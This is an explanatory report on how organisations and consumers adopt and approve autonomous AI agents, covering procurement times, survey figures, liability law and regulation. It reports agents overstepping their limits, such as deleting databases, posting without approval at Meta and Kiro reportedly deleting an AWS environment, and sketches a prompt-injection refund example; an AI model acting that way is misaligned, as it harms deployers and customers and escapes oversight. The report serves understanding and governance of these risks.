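# Enterprise procurement and consumer adoption of autonomous AI agents

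## What does adopting an AI agent involve, and who decides?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal using tools, accounts or software, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. Companies use agents to write code and answer customers, and consumers use them to sort email or shop. Most agents run on a large language model, the kind of model that generates text in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

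Adopting an agent means choosing a product, giving it access to data and accounts, and dealing with the consequences of what it does with them. Organisations usually make these decisions through procurement, the process of selecting, checking, contracting for and renewing a product. A consumer signs up, often within minutes, because a friend recommended the agent or the brand is familiar.

### One refund, handled twice

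Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. An employee pastes the message and the shop's refund policy into a chatbot, which drafts a reply. The employee then looks up the order, refunds the money through the payment system and sends the reply.

Suppose the shop has connected an agent to its mailbox, order records and payment system. The agent reads the message, finds the order, compares the delivery date with the policy, issues the payment, writes to the customer and closes the case. The employee may see a line in a log, or nothing.

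The chatbot and the agent could use the same underlying model and differ only in their access. An employee has a chance to catch a chatbot's bad sentence, whereas an agent could send money to the wrong account, possibly many times, before anyone looks. The agent also exposes the shop to prompt injection, in which text planted in material the agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. For example, a dishonest customer could hide a line in the complaint telling the system to refund ten kettles. The same line might fool a chatbot, but an employee would still decide whether to issue the refund.

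The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since a shop can set its agent to wait for a person's approval before it pays. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey of companies, count as agents only systems that run on general-purpose models, act in the real world, and plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. A tool that drafts one reply on request falls outside that definition, whatever its vendor calls it. (The vendor is the company that sells or supplies an agent, whether or not it built the underlying model.)

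### User, payer, approver and the person harmed

The deployer is the organisation or person who puts an agent to use and gives it access to data and accounts. In consumer adoption, one person uses the agent, pays for it, approves its access to a mailbox and suffers if it deletes the wrong folder. The decision also affects people who had no say in it, because the mailbox contains messages they wrote.

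In the shop, the four roles belong to different people. A support clerk uses the agent. The head of customer service pays for it from a budget. Security staff and lawyers approve it after a safety review, which covers its security, data handling, permissions and behaviour. If the agent leaks card details, the leak harms customers, and also harms the shop through claims and lost trade. These people also know different things about the agent. The clerk sees how it behaves day to day but has probably never read the contract, and the lawyer who has read it may never have watched the agent work.

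Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports on a survey of more than 2,000 Americans, conducted with the pollster Ipsos. People whose employer paid for their AI subscription were far more likely to use it for work than people on free accounts, and those who paid for themselves fell in between. An employee who pays for a tool privately and uses it on company business is both user and payer, and the employer may carry the risk without having approved anything.

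### Four ways in

The most visible route is central purchase. An organisation compares vendors, often runs a pilot (a limited trial before deciding on wider use), carries out its checks and signs a contract. Somebody fills each of the four roles, and the organisation has a point at which it can refuse.

That moment is easier to miss when a supplier adds the agent in an update to software the organisation already owns, such as an email suite or a customer database. The contract is in place and the product already holds the data, so the organisation decides only whether to switch the agent off, not whether to buy it. Any earlier review may have examined a product that could store records but not act on them.

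Individual sign-up needs only an email address and perhaps a bank card. This is an ordinary consumer choice at home, but at work it can become unapproved use, the use of AI tools for the job without the employer's permission. People can also install open-source agent software themselves by downloading the code, running it on their own machine and connecting it to a model and to their accounts. They choose the agent's permissions, often with no sales contract or support desk. Anyone may inspect and change the code, but inspecting it takes skill and time.

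Companies also build software themselves. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the function with coding agents. A company that builds an agent this way has no outside vendor to question about it, although the coding agent it used came in by one of the four routes.

AI enters firms through workers' own use as well as through formal adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that from November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it in their tasks at 23% of firms. Weighted by employment, the shares were 32% and 41%. Some workers used AI at firms that had not formally adopted it, and some firms had adopted it without any worker using it for tasks. These figures cover all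 kinds of AI, so they don't show how often agents enter firms by each route.

### What a buyer can see

How much the choice of route matters depends on what a buyer could learn by examining the product more closely. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before purchase (the style of a dress), from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only by using the product (the taste of canned tuna). In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge reliably even after using the product. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers in much the same way whether or not the organ was diseased, and so never learns whether the operation was necessary.

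An agent has qualities of all these kinds. Its subscription price is a search quality, since the vendor publishes it. The full cost is less clear when the vendor charges by the amount of text the model processes. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said AI operating costs had constrained their use. Speed is an experience quality, since buyers can judge it after a few days of use.

Privacy is mostly a credence quality. Customers can read a vendor's privacy policy beforehand, but they cannot see what happens on the vendor's servers, and if their personal details surface a year later, they will rarely be able to trace where they came from.

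Rare harmful actions are even harder to assess, because a user may run too few tasks to see one. If an agent does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks on average, and each task is independent, someone who gives it 500 tasks has about a 95% chance of seeing no such action. A company that pilots it on 1,000 tasks still has about a 90% chance of seeing none. After 500 tasks without a failure, a user can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.6%, which is sixty times the actual rate in this example. A company that runs 100,000 tasks a month should expect about ten failures a month. For a deployer of that size, the failure rate becomes an experience quality, provided someone keeps the logs and recognises failures, but most individuals still have to take it on trust.

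George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars, explains why hidden quality matters for the whole market, not just for buyers who get a bad car. In its example, cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should sell. But buyers see only the price, *p*. Only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell at that price, so the average quality on offer is at most *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at no more than 3/2 × *p*/2, or 3*p*/4, which is below *p* at every price, so no car sells. Owners of good cars leave the market because they cannot get paid for the quality.

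Agents do sell, so the extreme result does not carry over. Buyers can observe much of what they want, such as whether the code runs or the email gets sent, but the argument still applies to what they cannot observe. A vendor that spends heavily on testing for rare failures has higher costs, and customers who cannot tell it apart from other vendors have little reason to pay the difference. Agents also differ from used cars because the owner of a used car knows its faults, while the vendor of an agent may not know how often it will misbehave in a customer's accounts. Akerlof also described arrangements that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Much of what organisations demand from vendors, and much of what consumers rely on instead, are arrangements of this kind.

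### How many people and companies use AI, and how many use agents

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of American workplaces use AI, a figure Goldman Sachs took from the Census Bureau's regular business survey, and that 28.2% expect to use it within six months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% for December 2025 to early May 2026.

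Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker for August 2026 reports that 16% of employees use AI at work daily, another 16% use it a few times a week, and 53% in all use it at least a few times a year. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

Agents are much less common than chatbots. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 47% of respondents' organisations were scaling chatbots, meaning they had moved from trials to broad use, while about two in ten were scaling agents. In organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents reported scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier, while in smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. There is less evidence on consumers. *40% of Americans would let AI agents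 act for them* (Rijo, 2026) cites a survey of 7,675 people in which 8% of US adults used agentic AI.

### Reading the surveys

Estimates of AI use vary widely depending on what surveys measure. In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared three reputable surveys from the end of 2025. One found that 18% of firms had adopted AI, and another that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had. Both can be right because large firms are the most likely to adopt AI and employ a large share of workers. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of all workers. The third survey asked individuals about their own use and found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI on the job.

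Survey wording also affects adoption figures. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" and began asking about use in any business function. Reported use jumped, and figures from before and after the change are not one continuous series. Wording affects consumer polls too. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 24% of those surveyed in February said they used chatbots daily, three times the share that Edelman gives for near-daily use a month later. Pew asked people how often they use chatbots, while Epoch AI asked on how many days of the past week they had used AI. People may well report more frequent use when they describe a habit than when they count days.

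Weekly figures also disagree. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), published in April, found that 50% of adults had used AI in the past week, while Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) put the figure at 65% in May. Growth over such a short period is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Edelman's series will also change, because its answer scale stops at "5 or more days" from October, according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026).

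Statistics on agents need more care, because many come from companies with something to sell. Security vendors benefit when agents look dangerous, and investors in AI companies benefit when adoption looks fast. Anthropic, which sells the models inside many agents, based *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* on a survey of more than 500 technical leaders and on accounts of deployments at named companies.

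Even honest surveys of this kind can mislead through their choice of respondents. The consultancy Deloitte reports that 74% of respondents expect their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027, but all 3,235 respondents work directly on their organisation's AI programme. McKinsey's sample is also skewed, though less strongly. Nearly nine in ten of its respondents say their organisation regularly uses AI, compared with the Census Bureau's figure of one workplace in four, and more than a third of those who gave a company size work for billion-dollar companies. Its 40% figure for agents therefore describes large organisations that are interested in AI. Results that go against the publisher's interest deserve more weight. For example, McKinsey sells advice on AI, but it found that the share of organisations reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was 37%, unchanged from a year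 earlier.

People's stated plans are weaker evidence than their past actions, though how much weaker depends on the question. Businesses forecast their own use of AI fairly well. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels compared firms' expectations with actual use six months later and found an average gap of less than two percentage points, with large differences between industries. The early forecasts were too high. TechInformed reports from the same research that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

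Forecasts of the consequences are less accurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, about double the share who now report that it did. Consumers' answers about handing tasks to agents are even less reliable, since few have tried it. YouGov found that 56% of Americans would not let an AI shop for them at all, and the 40% in Rijo's headline who would let agents act for them outnumber the 8% who use one by five to one.

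## Why do organisations ask for more assurance than individuals?

An individual and a large company can use the same agent, with the same faults, and reasonably check it to very different degrees. Assurance means evidence that an agent will behave acceptably, and a remedy if it does not. A company usually has more reason to pay for assurance because it runs more tasks, holds other people's data, and answers to customers and regulators when something goes wrong. The employees who approve the purchase also have their own reasons to want it.

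### The same error rate at different volumes

Suppose an agent makes an error costing €200 once in every 1,000 tasks on average, so the expected loss is 20 cents per task. (All figures here are illustrative.) A safety review costs €40,000 and halves the number of errors, which saves 10 cents per task.

| Deployer | Tasks a month | Expected loss a month | Saved by the review | Time to recover €40,000 |
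|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 | €4 | €2 | about 1,667 years |
| Small firm | 2,000 | €400 | €200 | almost 17 years |
| Large firm | 50,000 | €10,000 | €5,000 | 8 months |

An individual never recovers the cost of the review, and a small firm hardly does. A firm needs to run about 33,000 tasks a month to recover the cost within a year, so this reason for a review applies to heavy users, not to organisations as such.

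Individuals can also check an agent's work themselves instead of relying on assurance. A person who spends a minute on each result can review 20 tasks in 20 minutes and catch some mistakes before they do any harm. At the same pace, a firm with 50,000 tasks a month would need more than 800 hours, the work of about five full-time employees, which would probably cost it more than the errors do.

A review is easier to justify if people can share it. If 20,000 people each run 20 tasks a month, they run 400,000 in total. Halving their errors would save them €40,000 a month, so one review would pay for itself in a month, but none of them has a reason to commission it alone. The vendor could commission it and recover the cost by charging each customer €2, but it has little reason to if customers cannot tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one, as with Akerlof's used cars.

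### One rare, very large loss

Some failures cost far more than €200. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. An agent with access to a production server erased a finished season of television, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

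Suppose the firm's agent also has a one-in-ten-million chance on each task of destroying a customer database, at a cost of €5 million. That adds 50 cents to the expected loss per task, more than the 20 cents from ordinary errors, and raises the firm's expected monthly loss from €10,000 to €35,000. If the review halves this rare risk too, it saves €17,500 a month and pays for itself in a little over two months. If it catches only ordinary errors, it still takes eight months to pay for itself.

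The firm would probably not see any of this in its accounts. It runs 600,000 tasks a year, so the chance of the disaster in any one year is about 6%. A pilot would not reveal it either. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the firm would have to run about 30 million tasks without such a failure, which would take 50 years.

An organisation can, however, limit the size of the loss without knowing its probability. If a backup keeps the damage to €50,000, the expected monthly loss from the rare event falls from €25,000 to €250. Removing the agent's power to delete the database would reduce it further. This is the reason for least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. It is also why an organisation may care more about an agent's permissions than about its average error rate. Averages also understate the danger to a firm that a €5 million loss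 would bankrupt.

An individual's worst loss is usually smaller in euros than an organisation's, though it may hurt as much. If the same event would cost an individual €20,000, it adds only 4 cents to their expected monthly loss.

### Other people's data and live systems

A person's agent may expose one mailbox, whereas a company's can expose the records of millions of customers. EU data protection law reflects this difference by exempting purely personal and household activity while requiring organisations to have a legal basis for handling personal data and to keep it secure.

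In 2026 an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an in-house agent to analyse it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed its flawed advice, which exposed sensitive data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reports that Meta confirmed the agent had posted without approval and said there was no evidence that any employee had accessed the data. Blocking the agent's access to the data would not have prevented the exposure, because an employee caused it by following the agent's advice.

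The other well-known case is a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in December 2025, and its cause remains in dispute. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a summary by GeekWire. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool. It said the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it.

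Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has an interest in blaming the settings, but both accounts could be true if the agent took a destructive step that its permissions should have blocked. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is sensible under either account. In March 2026, in a separate dispute over outages in its online store, Amazon said that only one recent incident had involved AI tools and that AI had not caused it. Outsiders can rarely check such statements, so it is hard for other buyers to learn from them.

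### Answering to customers

An organisation that puts an AI system in front of customers may have to pay for what the system tells them. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and could not get a partial refund.

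Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 (C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees).

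As Business Law Today points out, this is not a court decision. It also concerned a chatbot that gave information, not an agent that acted on it. It did not settle whether a contract term could have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on its terms but did not provide them. The reasoning would still make it hard for the shop with the broken kettle to blame its refund agent for a wrong answer. An award of this size hardly matters to an airline, but an automated system can give the same wrong answer to thousands of customers.

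Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has already extended the principle to agents. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's actions as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The document gives the example of a refund agent that overlooks a shop's extended returns policy. It advises having someone with suitable experience review the agent's exchanges regularly.

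The guidance also warns that a business may break the law if it fails to check that its vendor has trained the agent properly. The business therefore has a legal reason to question the vendor. A contract may let it recover money from the vendor afterwards, but the business remains responsible to its customers.

### Duties to regulators

The EU's AI Act adds duties for organisations that use AI in areas it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, education and credit. Its *Article 26* requires these organisations to follow the system's instructions, monitor how it works and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the vendor or distributor and the authorities.

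A bank that uses an agent to assess loan applications from individuals must tell applicants that it is doing so and give trained staff the authority to oversee the agent. Financial law already regulates how banks govern themselves, so under the Act, following those rules meets the monitoring duty, and the bank keeps the agent's logs with its other regulatory records. It has to keep only the logs under its control, so it needs to find out before it signs a contract which logs the vendor will give it.

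These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared by then. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Credit assessment is in the earlier group, according to National Law Review.

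An organisation that signs a three-year contract today will still be using the agent when the first rules take effect. But many common agents, including most that write code or handle refunds, fall outside the high-risk categories, so the Act explains a bank's or hospital's caution better than a software company's. The Act places no such duties on private individuals, because its definition of a deployer, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, excludes people who use AI for "a personal non-professional activity".

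### The person who signs

An organisation carries the financial and legal risk of an agent, but the person who has to approve it may have different interests. Suppose an agent would save a company €300,000 a year and has a 5% chance each year of causing a loss of €1 million. On average, the company gains €250,000 a year by adopting it. But the head of security, who must approve it, gets none of the savings and could lose their job if the loss occurs. Refusing, or asking for one more document, is safer for them even when the company would do better to go ahead.

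In the AWS case, Amazon blamed a person's configuration of access, not the agent. The other evidence for this cause is mostly an argument from incentives. Incentives also push the other way, because the manager who wants the agent gains if it succeeds. But if the argument is right, some of the paperwork organisations ask for protects the approver more than it protects customers. An auditor's report can show that the approver followed the rules even if it reveals little about how the agent behaves.

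A consumer has no such conflict of interest, and doesn't have to justify the choice to an employer.

### What protects a consumer whose agent errs

People might also ask for less assurance because they expect their bank or the law to cover a loss. In the United States, that expectation is only partly justified. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, puts the usual limit on a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments at $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card. Those limits help someone whose card details are stolen, but they may not apply when someone's own agent buys the wrong thing, because the law may treat that payment as authorised.

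Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), also from a law firm, explains the rules for each kind of payment. For debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account, the law presumes that people who hand over their payment credentials have authorised the agent's payments, even when the agent goes beyond what they intended. Credit card holders, however, can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.

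The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) likewise warns that "consumers may be liable for mistakes their agents make". Card networks go further than the law requires by waiving cardholders' liability for unauthorised payments, but agents may pay through newer systems without the same protection, including some that use cryptocurrency. The association represents banks, which would have to cover more losses if the law treated agents' mistakes as unauthorised payments. Goodwin regards the division of risk between banks and their customers as largely settled, but the Bank Policy Institute, another industry group, told Congress that the questions were only beginning to get attention, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster.

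A claim against the agent's vendor is even less certain. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a flight that meets all of the traveller's instructions but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. No statute settles whether the traveller authorised that ticket, so the answer depends on what the traveller asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. The vendor's terms may limit the claim further, and a consumer usually has to accept them as written.

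Consumer law helps most when the buyer can return the purchase. A British shopper can usually cancel an online order for a kettle within 14 days of receiving it, even if an agent chose it, but this right does not cover flights. A business that offers an agent as a service also has duties to its users. For example, the Competition and Markets Authority expects a deal-comparison agent to give accurate results and disclose how much of the market it has searched.

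Companies often have less protection than consumers against unauthorised payments. Under US state law, a business and its bank can agree on a security procedure, and if the bank follows it in good faith, a payment generally binds the business even if nobody authorised it. A company that gives an agent access to its bank account therefore has more reason than a consumer to prevent bad payments.

### Lack of control or lack of reliability?

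In *CAGE-1*, a proposed framework for evaluating companies' agents, Sure (2026) argues that enterprises distrust even capable agents because they find the agents' behaviour hard to limit, observe, prove and govern. This "trust barrier" has five parts. A company may not know which actions an agent can safely take, whether the agent had the authority to take them, or who answers for a mistake. It may also be unable to reconstruct what happened or, most important for Sure, to stop an invalid action before it takes effect.

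In one of the paper's examples, an employee asks a finance agent to pay a supplier $75,000. The employee may request payments, but company policy requires a second person to approve anything above $50,000. The agent has the right supplier, bank details and amount, so it would pass an accuracy test. But it should only prepare the payment, then hold it until a second person approves it.

The simpler explanation is that agents are unreliable, and companies will ask for less assurance as agents improve. Many failures have been reported. In *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, Cawley (2026) reports that these firms said it had affected their business or customers. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. ITPro cites SailPoint research in which 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorised systems. Cyera and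 SailPoint both sell security products. These figures also don't show which of the two explanations is right, because an agent that opens the wrong files may have misunderstood its task or may have had access that nobody meant to give it.

The individual cases involve different kinds of failure. Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information. Amazon attributed the AWS incident to permissions. Meta's agent posted bad advice without approval.

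How companies treat their own staff is a better test. Many require a second signature on large payments, even from accountants who rarely make mistakes, because it also guards against fraud and establishes who is responsible. Those reasons would remain if the accountants were more accurate, so Sure is right that reliability is not the whole problem, though it is a large part. In the expected-loss example, an agent that never destroyed a database would need no backup against that risk. Companies rely on controls partly because they cannot measure failure rates that low.

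Sure's account, which the paper supports with illustrative scenarios rather than a survey of companies, is less able to explain why individuals ask for less assurance. A consumer's agent is probably at least as hard to audit as a company's, since few consumers keep or read logs. If difficulty of control were enough to produce distrust, consumers would ask for just as much assurance as companies do. Sure accepts that a lightweight consumer assistant may not need every check, and argues that the evidence required should rise with the consequences of the agent's actions. By that standard, someone whose agent manages their life savings should ask for more assurance than a company whose agent summarises public web pages.

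## How long does an organisation take to approve an agent?

Purchasing managers at large American companies most often say that approving AI software takes about four months. Public bodies can take more than a year. Most available figures come from businesses that sell purchasing software or invest in AI companies, and the figures cover AI products in general, not agents alone.

### Survey answers and recorded times

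Levelpath's *AI Tops Enterprise Buying Priorities Yet Takes the Longest to Buy* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 purchasing managers in the United States. The most common answer for how long AI purchases took was 16 to 20 weeks, given by a quarter of respondents, compared with 7 to 10 weeks for standard software. *How Long Should an Enterprise Software Purchase Take?* (Rose, 2026) gives a less striking comparison from the same survey, in which 72% of AI purchases above $10,000 took 11 weeks or more, against 57% of traditional ones. AI purchases also involve more people. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* puts the average buying group at 14 members for products with generative AI features and seven for those without.

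*Harnessing Enterprise Value* (Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami, 2026), a report by the venture capital firm Madrona, surveyed 150 managers at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Of these managers, 52% said it took less than six months to get from first meeting to signed contract, 31% said six to nine months and 17% said longer.

Those are managers' estimates. Vertice, which like Levelpath sells purchasing software, has records of its customers' transactions, but they cover all kinds of software, not just agents. Its *Procurement cycle time by contract value* (2026) gives an average of 56 days for contracts under $10,000 and 91 days for those above $100,000. None of these sources breaks the times down by company size, but contract value is a rough substitute, since large companies tend to sign large contracts.

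The best independent measurement comes from England's National Health Service (NHS), which launched a £21 million programme in July 2023 to bring AI for chest scans to 66 hospital trusts. The tools flagged urgent cases and possible symptoms for staff. They were not agents, but they had to pass similar checks. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed the programme through interviews, meetings and documents. The NHS expected contracts by November 2023, but the three regional networks studied most closely signed theirs in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025, almost two years after the launch, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the tools.

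### From need to renewal

Suppose a retailer with several thousand employees wants an agent to handle refunds. The head of customer service sponsors the purchase, but someone with a budget must also agree. Fu and colleagues found that the central IT department held the AI budget and made the decision at 37% of companies, while the department that wanted the tool did both at 27%. Purchases often stall at this stage because the need changes. Rose reports that 56% of buyers in the Levelpath survey said this had delayed or derailed a purchase in the past year.

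Technical staff usually draw up the shortlist, and a product can be left off because they don't have time to try it. *Your enterprise customers don’t know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026) surveyed 123 senior managers, and a third said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test tools. An organisation may save time by choosing a vendor it already uses.

In the pilot, the agent might propose refunds for a few weeks while clerks approve each one. The clerks can end the project by ignoring the agent. In a survey by Fu and colleagues, 65% of respondents listed strong adoption by users among the top three factors behind the decision to expand a pilot, and 49% listed a clear financial return. A pilot can also drag on because nobody can tell whether it has worked. About 70% of the managers in Yen's survey did not measure AI's impact.

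Security and privacy staff can refuse the agent or cut its permissions, for instance by letting it read orders but not issue payments. Buyers blame this stage for delays more than any other. G2 (2026), a software-review company, found that 39% of more than 1,000 buyers said security review caused delays, rising to 50% at large companies. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 21% of 250 security leaders had seen significant delays to agent roll-outs or a reduced scope. Apono, which sells access controls, commissioned that survey.

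Vertice's *Procurement process stage completion times* (2026) reports that security approval takes 7.3 days on average. Most software is approved quickly, which lowers the average. In the first quarter of 2026, the average was 7.1 days and 55% of approvals took less than a day, so the rest must have averaged about 15 days. An agent that can pay out money is likely to be among the slower cases.

Lawyers can hold up the contract over data use or liability. In Vertice's figures, negotiation takes 13.1 days on average and legal approval takes 11. Many companies' lawyers wait for the security review to finish before they start their own. Doing both reviews at once would save a week at most, based on these averages.

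The finance department can still reject a deal after everyone else has agreed to it. Nearly half of G2's respondents said their chief financial officer had vetoed an approved deal in the past year. AI deals are easy to veto because their costs are hard to predict, and 35% of Levelpath's respondents had received AI bills that exceeded their budget.

The engineers who run the retailer's order and payment systems then have to connect the agent, and they can refuse or put other work first. In the survey by Fu and colleagues, integration was the most common reason for abandoning a pilot, with 55% placing it in their top three, compared with 52% for security, privacy or compliance and 27% for a product that did not work as promised. But 31% ranked security and compliance first, about twice as many as ranked integration first.

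A cautious retailer releases the agent in stages. It might let the agent pay refunds of up to €20 on its own, then raise the limit if the logs show few errors. The head of customer service can halt the release at any stage. Each stage takes time because the agent has to handle enough cases for errors to appear.

The sponsor or the finance department can drop the agent at renewal. Vertice's *Procurement cycle time* gives an average of 90.5 days for renewals and 53.9 for new purchases. Renewals may take longer only because companies start them early, as Vertice advises.

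A purchase can stall without anyone rejecting it because so many people are able to refuse. Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft says in IT Brew's *Why does buying software take so long?* that stalled evaluations are usually those where "every stakeholder has veto power, but nobody has decision authority".

### How many pilots reach production

Fu and colleagues found that 83% of companies had turned fewer than half of their AI pilots into scaled deployments in the past 12 months. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies for *2025*, a yearly report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, and found that 47% of AI deals reached production, compared with 25% for traditional software.

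Both figures can be true because one counts companies and the other counts deals. The average company in Madrona's survey converted about a third of its pilots, if each answer is taken at its midpoint. The share of all pilots that succeed can be much higher if the companies with the highest conversion rates also run the most pilots. For example, if 83 companies each run 10 pilots and convert three, while 17 companies each run 40 and convert 28, then 83% of companies convert fewer than half of their pilots, but 48% of all pilots succeed (725 of 1,510).

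The surveys also start counting at different points. Tully and colleagues count a deal only once an organisation has committed to exploring a product, so they may leave out casual trials that Madrona's respondents would call pilots. In Madrona's survey, a pilot that began last month lowers a company's rate even though it may still succeed.

Both firms invest in AI companies, and Menlo has a stake in Anthropic. Neither figure is a conversion rate for agents, since Tully and colleagues classed only 16% of companies' AI deployments as true agents. Some pilots are abandoned because a review finds a good reason to stop, so an abandoned pilot is not always a purchasing failure.

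### How US federal agencies buy AI

The main federal rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from its director numbered M-25-22, sets out the procedure. The memorandum covers contracts from tenders issued since the end of September 2025, but not national security systems or common products with some AI inside, such as word processors.

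An agency first brings together specialists in fields such as purchasing, security, privacy and law. They judge whether the system is likely to have a "high-impact" use, one where its output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The agency then researches the market, asks for demonstrations and tests the products as far as practicable before awarding a contract. An official must authorise the system before anyone deploys it.

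The contract must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. The agency's own evaluations should use test data the vendor cannot see, so that the vendor cannot tune the product to the test.

In December 2025, a second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025), added requirements for language models. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. The memorandum implements President Trump's order that the government buy only truthful and ideologically neutral models, so it does not cover how an agent behaves once it has access to accounts. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

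The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has since written a standard contract clause. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Vendors must tell the government within seven days about material changes that weaken a model's safeguards, increase its bias or degrade its performance. The government may suspend use of a model at any time.

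The two memoranda set deadlines for agencies to update their policies, but none for completing a purchase. Forrester's *New Report Released On The State Of Buying In The Public Sector* gives a worldwide average of 14 internal participants in a public purchase.

### When the model changes during the review

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A company that began a six-month approval that day would finish on 9 December, after versions 5.1 and 5.2 had appeared. It could then deploy the version it had tested, if that was still on sale, or a newer one it had not tested.

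Much of the approval would still be valid, because a new version does not alter the contract, the agent's permissions or the company's backups. It can alter how the agent behaves, so the company should repeat its behavioural tests. Other changes call for different checks:

| Change | What the company no longer knows | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How the agent behaves on the company's tasks | Repeat the pilot's test cases before switching |
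| Vendor sends some tasks to another model | Which model does the work | Test both models |
| New power, such as issuing payments | How much damage an error could do | New security review |
| New source of data | What could leak, and who could plant instructions | New security and privacy review |
| New storage terms or location | Who holds the data, and for how long | New privacy and legal review |
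| New screen layout | Nothing that affects safety | None |

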